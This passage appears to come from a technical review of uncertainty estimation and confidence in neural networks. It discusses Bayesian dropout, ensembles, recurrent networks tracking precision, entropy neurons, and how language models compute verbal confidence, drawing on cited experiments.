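Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data and so have more of both. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary confidence of a plain network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but they had fitted it to corruptions of the same severity, and it was no longer the best at the next level.

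Mucsányi and colleagues checked the aleatoric estimates against how much human annotators disagreed about each photograph. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all the methods, so the estimates contain some information about real ambiguity.

The problem also arises with Earth observation data. *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?* (2024) used such data, with a known amount of noise, to test two methods on a network that predicts biomass. The noise estimates were good, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97, but they improved with more training data, and the relative error of one method fell from 23.3% to 20.9%. The true noise hadn't changed, so the limited training data had been affecting the aleatoric estimate. The study concludes that these methods can barely separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

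### Tests on recurrent networks

The evidence that epistemic uncertainty collapses, and that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate, comes mostly from image classifiers, and none from recurrent networks. The most direct test on LSTMs is by Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. They trained several kinds of LSTM to classify English voice commands, find names in Danish news and label parts of speech in Finnish. They checked whether the networks were more uncertain about unfamiliar text, such as commands outside the known categories, Danish tweets, or Finnish poetry and hospital records. The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, where 0.50 is chance.

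| | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| LSTM with dropout | – | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| LSTM with Gaussian weights | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Finite-state LSTM | – | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The ensemble was best or nearly best in every language, but a plain LSTM with no sampling did nearly as well in English and Finnish. The Danish result for Gaussian weights varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17. These scores also overstate how well the networks did, because Ulmer and colleagues calculated several measures of uncertainty for each network and the table shows the best one.

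A simpler explanation for the two scores of 0.51 in Finnish is that those networks had largely failed to learn the task. They labeled only 27% of words correctly, against 75% for the plain LSTM. Their poor uncertainty estimates are therefore weak evidence about the Bayesian method in general, though their low accuracy does show that the method can make training harder.

Ulmer and colleagues also followed uncertainty word by word through individual sentences. The mutual information was low, so most of the total uncertainty appeared to be aleatoric. However, they looked at only a few sentences, and mutual information can also be low because the sampled networks are too similar.

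Fang and colleagues got a more favorable result with their soil model. They trained a separate LSTM on each of 18 river basins and tested it elsewhere. The spread across dropout masks was smallest inside the training basin, somewhat larger in neighboring regions and much larger far away. The inputs did not include location, so the difference must have come from properties such as climate and soil texture. Wetter regions might produce larger signals and therefore more dropout variance, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the same regions should then stand out whichever basin the network was trained on. The result is good evidence that the variance can track unfamiliarity in an LSTM, at least after tuning.

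Neither study measured how the uncertainty changes with network size, so they do not show whether epistemic uncertainty collapses in large LSTMs.

### Scrambling the network

The tests so far concern the uncertainty of predictions. An uncertainty map of the inputs needs a separate test, because the spread of attributions across sampled networks also depends on the attribution method. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) proposes two such tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye argue that the network's explanations should become more uncertain in both tests, because each destroys what the network could have learned about the task.

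The test applied two attribution methods, LIME and guided backpropagation, to a small non-recurrent network that predicts house prices in California. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that passes back only positive signals. Dropconnect, in the table below, is a form of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of units.

| | Guided backpropagation, random weights | Guided backpropagation, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
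|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Dropconnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gaussian weights | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the ensemble passed every test. With Gaussian weights, the explanations became more certain as the network became more random, when they should have become less certain. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that dropout and ensembles always pass, but their results for dropout on house prices contradict this. They also claim in their abstract that ensembles pass with integrated gradients, a combination they didn't test.

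Dropout did pass both checks on CIFAR-10 with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, but there Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye measured whether the uncertainty map changed, not whether uncertainty rose. With shuffled labels, the uncertainty map for integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.89 to the original, where 1 means no change, and they still counted this as a pass. In their example with random weights, the map for integrated gradients became almost blank, which looks more like a fall in uncertainty than a rise.

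The ensemble may also have had an easier test. If each of its networks gets its own random weights, their explanations will differ. The dropout masks all act on a single set of random weights, so the variance depends on how large those weights are. A fairer test would shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes the same.

Passing these checks is still useful evidence, because an uncertainty map that doesn't change when the network loses everything it has learned can hardly show what the network learned. But the checks can't show that low variance marks an input the decision depends on. Showing that requires a deletion test.

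### What a useful variance implies

Defenders of these methods can reply that a variance doesn't need the right size or label to be useful. A hospital that sends its most uncertain 10% of cases to a doctor only needs to rank cases by uncertainty. If a higher dropout rate makes every variance nine times as large, the doctor sees the same patients. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar point about dropout, whose mutual information estimates fell in a narrow range. Those estimates might still be good enough to pick out the most uncertain case, but not where the actual values matter.

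The evidence supports this defense. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks had less epistemic uncertainty but were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. The total uncertainty of Fang and colleagues' soil model matched its errors well in the third year, which they had not used for tuning. In *Bayesian LSTMs in medicine*, the signals with high uncertainty looked abnormal or noisy, so they are worth a second look.

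But the Bayesian part often adds little to this usefulness. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods were about as good as an ordinary network at predicting which answers were wrong. A hospital may therefore get most of the benefit from an ordinary network's output probabilities.

The variance is good enough for deciding which cases to defer to a doctor if it tends to be high when the network is wrong. It can be high because a signal is noisy, the patient is unusual, or the case is close to the boundary between two diagnoses. The doctor doesn't need to know which, but we do if we want to explain how the network decides. Two LSTMs could flag the same heartbeats but use different parts of the recording to classify them.

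A variance that detects unfamiliar inputs is still evidence about how robust the network's calculations are. In the soil model, forecasts for distant regions depended more on which units were switched off, so the calculations were less robust there. To find out which inputs cause this, one could give the network a local weather record with the soil texture of a distant region. If the variance rises, soil texture is part of what makes the region unfamiliar. If the moisture forecast hardly changes while the variance rises, the network's uncertainty depends on soil texture much more than its forecast does.

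## Does the network use the uncertainty when it decides?

The spread across dropout masks in Fang and colleagues' soil model is calculated by comparing runs, so it plays no part in any single forecast, even if it is well calibrated. The noise in Heo and colleagues' attention model does affect the prediction, but nothing in training makes it measure how reliable a visit is. Whether a variance measures uncertainty and whether the network uses it are therefore separate questions.

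A network with fixed weights, like the one steering the robot whose camera fails, may also track its own uncertainty. To show that a network tracks its uncertainty and uses it to decide, a researcher has to find that uncertainty in the hidden state, change it, and see whether the network's behavior changes.

### Predicting a sequence that keeps changing

Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, used small networks that read sequences of 380 zeros and ones. A hidden probability sets how likely each symbol is to be a 1. At each step, this probability has a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new value between 0 and 1, and no signal marks the change. After each symbol, the network outputs its estimate of the probability that the next one will be a 1. It is trained only to make this prediction accurate, and its weights stay fixed during testing.

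The hard part is deciding how much a surprising symbol should count. A 0 after a long run of 1s may be chance, or it may be the first sign of a jump. Foucault and Meyniel measure the network's response with an effective learning rate,

$$\alpha_t = \frac{p_t - p_{t-1}}{x_t - p_{t-1}}$$

where $x_t$ is the new symbol and $p_t$ is the prediction made after it. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a 1, the learning rate is 0.2.

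An ideal observer would keep a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden probability. Let $m$ be the mean of that distribution and $\sigma^2$ its variance. Leaving jumps aside, Bayes' rule gives a learning rate of exactly

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{m(1-m)}$$

Suppose the observer starts with all values equally likely and sees five 1s and five 0s. The prediction is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the learning rate for the next symbol is 0.08. After fifty of each, the prediction is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.01. So to determine how far the next symbol should move the prediction, the observer also needs the precision, which Foucault and Meyniel define as $-\log \sigma$. When recent symbols suggest a jump, the distribution widens, the precision falls and the learning rate rises.

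Some researchers call this epistemic uncertainty too, although it depends on the symbols seen so far and not on the amount of training data.

The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \operatorname{sigm}(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
z_t &= \operatorname{sigm}(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
h_t &= z_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1-z_t) \circ \tanh\left(W_h x_t + r_t \circ (U_h h_{t-1}) + b_h\right)
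\end{aligned}
$$

The gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old state stays, and $r_t$ sets how much the old state contributes to the new content. Fixing $r_t$ at 1 and $z_t$ at 0 removes the gating and leaves the simplest kind of recurrent network.

Gated networks with 11 units scored 99% on a scale where always guessing 0.5 scores 0% and the ideal observer scores 100%. After jumps, their learning rates peaked at the same time as the ideal observer's and rose almost as high. A simple rule with a constant learning rate fell short of the ideal observer by ten times as much as the networks did.

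Networks without gating fell six times as far short as gated ones. This makes sense because without gates a new symbol always adds the same amount inside the hyperbolic tangent, and only the curve of that function can change the symbol's effect. Adding units improves performance slowly. An ungated network with 1,000 units reached 97.6%, and Foucault and Meyniel extrapolate that it would need more than 10,000 to match a gated network with 11.

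### Changing the precision inside the network

Foucault and Meyniel looked for the precision in the hidden state by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 units to the ideal observer's precision on 900 sequences, then testing it on 100 others. The sum's median correlation with the ideal observer's precision was 0.82 across 20 networks, although the networks had not been trained to report it. The precision read from the hidden state also predicted the next learning rate, with a correlation of −0.79, compared with −0.88 for the ideal observer.

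Neither correlation shows that the network uses the precision. In the ungated networks, the precision the researchers read out was largely a function of the prediction, so its relation to the learning rate could come from the prediction alone.

They therefore intervened. At 1,000 points in the sequences, they added a vector $q$ to the hidden state, chosen so that

$$q^\top w_p = 0, \qquad q^\top w_\psi = \delta, \qquad \lVert q \rVert = c$$

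Here $w_p$ holds the weights that turn the hidden state into the prediction, and $w_\psi$ holds the weights that read out the precision. The zero keeps the current prediction unchanged, $\delta$ is the chosen change in precision, and $c$ keeps the size of the disturbance constant. The rest of $q$ was random.

In the full gated networks, changing the precision changed the learning rate at the next symbol in the opposite direction. The effect grew with $\delta$. Every disturbance was the same size, so general damage to the hidden state can't explain this. The table compares the full networks with three reduced versions. Mutual information measures how much one can infer about the precision from the prediction, and it is 0.6 for the ideal observer.

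| Network | Distance from the ideal (full network = 1) | Mutual information between precision and prediction | Did changing the precision change the next learning rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gated network | 1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| No gating | 6 | 5.2 | No |
| No connections between different units | 4 | 1.3 | No |
| Recurrent weights left untrained | 12 | 1.9 | No |

An intervention supports the link from precision to the size of the next update. The match with the ideal observer's precision and the relation between precision and learning rate in undisturbed sequences are both correlations. The evidence that gating matters comes from comparing separately trained networks, since Foucault and Meyniel removed the gates before training. The intervention also doesn't identify which gates are responsible for the effect, and real sequences may never produce some of the disturbed hidden states.

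In a harder version of the task, one hidden probability applies after a 0 and another after a 1. The gated networks scored 98%, and Foucault and Meyniel could read out both estimates at once (correlation 0.97) along with the precision of each (0.77 and 0.76). Only one of the two estimates affects the next prediction, so the network is always storing an estimate and a precision that its current output doesn't need. Foucault and Meyniel report the intervention only for the simpler task, so the evidence for the precisions in the harder task is correlational.

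When the two probabilities always jumped together in training, the networks also learned to connect them. After a surprisingly long run of 1s, they changed their predictions of what would follow a 0, even though the run contained no 0s. This behavior is evidence that a suspected jump affects later predictions.

### Beliefs learned from reward

Networks trained only to predict reward can also develop something like a belief. In Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, the networks performed a task from earlier experiments on mice. A drink arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odor, except on 10% of trials, when it never comes. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that no drink is coming. By the time 90% of the drinks that do come would have arrived, that probability has risen from 10% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or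 about 53%.

An ideal observer would keep track of this with a belief, a probability for each hidden state the task could be in. Hennig and colleagues divided the task into 25 such states. They trained GRUs with 50 units to estimate future reward $V$, by reducing the error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The networks received only the odors and rewards, with no information about the hidden states.

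Training made the networks' hidden states more like the ideal beliefs. A linear readout of the hidden states explained 67% of the variance in those beliefs after training, up from 41% before. In a version of the task where the drink always came, the figure rose from 38% to 61%.

However, the figures from before training show that beliefs can be decoded even from a network that has learned nothing about the task. Its hidden state still carries traces of recent inputs, and the belief depends mostly on how long ago the last odor or reward came. Hennig and colleagues found that with suitable random weights, they could leave the recurrent connections untrained, fit only the readout, and estimate reward nearly as well as the fully trained networks did. They could decode beliefs from these networks too.

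The task doesn't require a belief either. Networks with only two units estimated reward accurately, but their hidden states were much less like beliefs. The reward estimate is a single number, so a network can compute it without representing all 25 probabilities.

Information that a researcher can decode may therefore have no effect on the output. The decoder's weights are not part of the network, which may have no connection that does the same job. A researcher could perfectly decode the exact copy of the click count in an earlier example, but the network could not use it because the unit storing it has no link to the output.

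Changes in the hidden state over time distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably than decoding did. Hennig and colleagues presented an odor, withheld the drink, and measured how long the hidden state took to return to its resting point. In networks whose training included trials without a drink, it returned soon after the last time the drink could have arrived. Every network trained with a drink on every trial took longer. This is better evidence than decoding because it doesn't depend on a fitted readout, but Hennig and colleagues did not test whether changing the belief inside a network would change its reward estimate.

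### Opting out

A choice that depends on uncertainty is more direct evidence that the network uses it. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained a network to judge which of two noisy signals was stronger. On a random half of the trials, a third, sure option appeared after the signals had ended. It always gave 0.7 times the reward for a correct answer, while a wrong answer earned nothing, so the best policy is to take the sure option whenever the chance of being right is below 70%.

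The network took the sure option more often when the signals were weak or brief. At the same signal strength and duration, it was more accurate when it declined the sure option than when the option was not available. Its choice must therefore have depended on the evidence it had accumulated on that trial, not only on having learned which kinds of trial are difficult. The network also couldn't prepare for the option by ignoring the signals, because the option appeared only after they had ended.

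Song and colleagues' design also includes an estimate of confidence that the deciding network doesn't use when it chooses. A second recurrent network, the value network, reads the deciding network's activity and predicts the coming reward. In the simpler task without a sure option, this prediction amounts to confidence, and it rises for strong signals in either direction. Training uses the prediction to judge whether a reward was better than expected. After training, removing the value network would leave the decisions unchanged. A researcher who studied only its output would find a sensible confidence curve that has no influence on the choice.

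The opt-out behavior doesn't require a separate representation of confidence either. The network could keep a running difference between the two signals, use its sign to choose an answer, and take the sure option when the difference is small. Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, modeled people's judgments similarly. Their network has two pools of units that excite themselves and inhibit each other. The pool that reaches a threshold determines the choice, and the gap between the pools at that moment serves as the measure of confidence.

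The model was fitted to the average response times and accuracy of six people who judged which way a pattern was tilted. The gap was then matched to each person's confidence ratings, which guaranteed that the model would reproduce the overall distribution of ratings. The model also reproduced how accuracy rose and response times fell as confidence increased, which the matching did not guarantee.

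People in the experiment responded faster after a trial on which they had been confident, and so did the model. In the model, this happens because some activity is left over when the next trial starts, not because a separate mechanism uses the confidence from one trial to adjust the next. Confidence can therefore predict later behavior without a separate step that uses it, which is why Foucault and Meyniel's intervention is much more informative than their correlation of −0.79.

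### Neurons that flatten the output

Networks can also compute confidence and choice through partly separate mechanisms. The best evidence comes from large language models, which are transformers. They build up a vector for each token (a word or part of one) through a stack of layers, instead of carrying one hidden state along the text as a recurrent network does. The results show that training can produce this separation, but an LSTM may work differently.

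*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which are neurons in the last layer that barely favor any token over another but still affect the output. A transformer ends its calculation by dividing its final vector by the standard deviation of the vector's elements, then multiplying the result by a matrix to give every possible next token a score, or logit. Entropy neurons add to the vector in directions that the matrix maps to nearly zero. This makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks all the logits.

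For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both logits changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, which lowers the confidence of the output but leaves the same token ranked first.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the prediction error changed, then repeated the test while holding the divisor constant. Holding the divisor constant removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar entropy neurons in several other models, including one with 7 billion weights.

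One of these neurons seems to keep the output from becoming too confident when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row, which made the second half easy to predict. When they kept the neuron from rising above its normal level during the repeat, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, meaning the output became more confident. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the damage from confident mistakes.

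A change in output entropy therefore doesn't have to come from the process that ranks the answers. Two versions of a model could rank the tokens almost identically but differ in confidence because of a few neurons at the end. That difference still affects the output if the program samples the next token from the probabilities. An LSTM could do something similar by lowering all its output gates together, which would shrink the vector behind its prediction, but these experiments didn't test that.

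### How a language model forms its stated confidence

People can also ask a language model how sure it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how a model produces its reply, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence. The model might assess the answer only when it outputs the rating, or it might do so while processing the answer and retrieve the result later.

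Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's activity at the line break right after the answer by adding a vector that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. The stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The request for a confidence rating comes later in the text, so the activity at the line break can't depend on it. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the rating, which fits the idea that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

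In a second test, known as patching, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and the stated confidence dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original activity at the line break, in a single layer, brought part of the confidence back. They also copied the activity at the line break from one question to another. Activity from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence one. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the line break carries information about confidence, not just the answer's content.

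They then blocked links that carry information between tokens. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the line break to the colon changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control link. Cutting the colon's direct links to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. In a longer prompt, cutting the link from the line break also made no difference, probably because information can travel through the many tokens in between. The line break is therefore one important store of confidence, but there may be others.

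Decoding alone would have given a much less specific picture, because Kumaran and colleagues could read the confidence from several positions, including the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect. Interventions are more demanding than decoding, as He and colleagues' calculations for small networks show, but without them positions like this one would have looked like part of the mechanism.

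The model seems to evaluate its answer separately after producing it, rather than just reporting how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in the confidence ratings, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activity at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating.

In the experiments, the model rates an answer it has already given. The results show that the stored confidence affects this rating, but they don't show whether it affects the choice of answer. Kumaran and colleagues cite later work that gives the same position a role in detecting errors, which would be a wider use.

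Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, studied eight language models and reached a different conclusion. They trained a probe on the last layer's activity at the end of a question to predict how often the model would answer correctly. When they disabled or restored parts of the model on tasks that mostly require recalling facts, the same parts affected both accuracy and the probe's output, which suggests that the two depend on shared mechanisms.

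The results are compatible, because a model could use the same parts to recall a fact and assess its chances of being right, then evaluate the finished answer in an additional step. The researchers built the probe themselves, and because it reads the last layer, damage to anything that feeds that layer can change its output. In one case, a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" lowered the probability of the correct answer but raised the probe's confidence.

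### Sudden jumps in confidence

Some newer transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly before they answer. Like recurrent networks, they keep updating a state with the same weights, but each step is another round of calculation on the same input. A researcher can apply the model's readout after each round and plot how confident the answer would have been at that point. A sudden rise in the curve can look like the moment the model decides.

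Lam-Muir (2026) examined such a rise in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, using a model with 30 million weights. The model had learned 2,000 artificial facts, and each question required it to chain up to ten of them. The right answer typically took the lead after one round for questions that needed a single fact and after four rounds for those that needed ten. In the round when it took the lead, the gap between the top two answers changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits, depending on the length of the chain. An increase of 5.8 logits multiplies the top answer's probability relative to the runner-up's by more than 300.

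Lam-Muir defines the event as the first round in which the right answer ranks first, so the answer overtakes its rivals at that point by definition, and only the size of the jump is informative. The jump exceeded the 90th percentile of comparable changes near the threshold in 96% of cases, although there were only 71 such changes to compare it with.

The readout showed very little of the work before the jump. The intermediate facts in the chain were never the top answer in any round, even though the model must have combined them somehow. After the jump, the readout was stable but the state kept moving. About 96% of that movement (in squared distance) was a change in the length of the state vector, which the rescaling before the readout removes.

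After the jump, the state moved twice as far per round as before in raw distance, but its direction changed only 6% as much. Lam-Muir first interpreted a dip in the raw speed as the calculation becoming less active at the moment of decision, but withdrew that interpretation when further checks showed that the dip came from changes in the vector's length.

The state's direction did change more in the round with the jump, by 1.62 times as much as in earlier rounds. In the rescaled state that the readout receives, the ratio was 1.46, just below the threshold of 1.5 that Lam-Muir had set in advance, so Lam-Muir locates the jump at the readout. Whether the model uses the jump for anything is also unclear, because it always ran for a fixed number of rounds. Lam-Muir proposes testing this by forcing an answer just before and just after the jump. The results come from one small model, trained twice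 from the same random seed.

The same caution applies to confidence curves from recurrent networks. Part of a sudden rise can come from the conversion of logits into probabilities. If the gap between two answers grows steadily from −6 to −3, 0, 3 and 6 logits, the probability of one of them goes from 0.2% to 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. The evidence increases evenly, but most of the visible change happens in two steps. (Lam-Muir avoided this problem by measuring logits.)

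A flat curve can be just as misleading. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, followed the states of four larger models over 128 rounds. The state after each layer settled at a fixed point in three of them but kept drifting in the fourth, Ouro. Steady confidence in a model like Ouro wouldn't show that the calculation had finished. Different layers also settle at different points, so a curve that includes every layer can keep going up and down after the model has settled. Comparing the same layer from round to round avoids this problem.

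When the molecule-writing LSTM produces C1CCCCC1, the probability of a closing 1 may stay low for several carbon atoms and then rise sharply. The rise shows when closing the ring became a likely next step, not when the LSTM stored the open ring. To find that out, a researcher could replace the units' activations with those from a string where ring 2 is open, testing each step separately. If a replacement made just after the opening digit already changes the closing digit to 2, the units were carrying information about which ring was open while the confidence curve was still flat.
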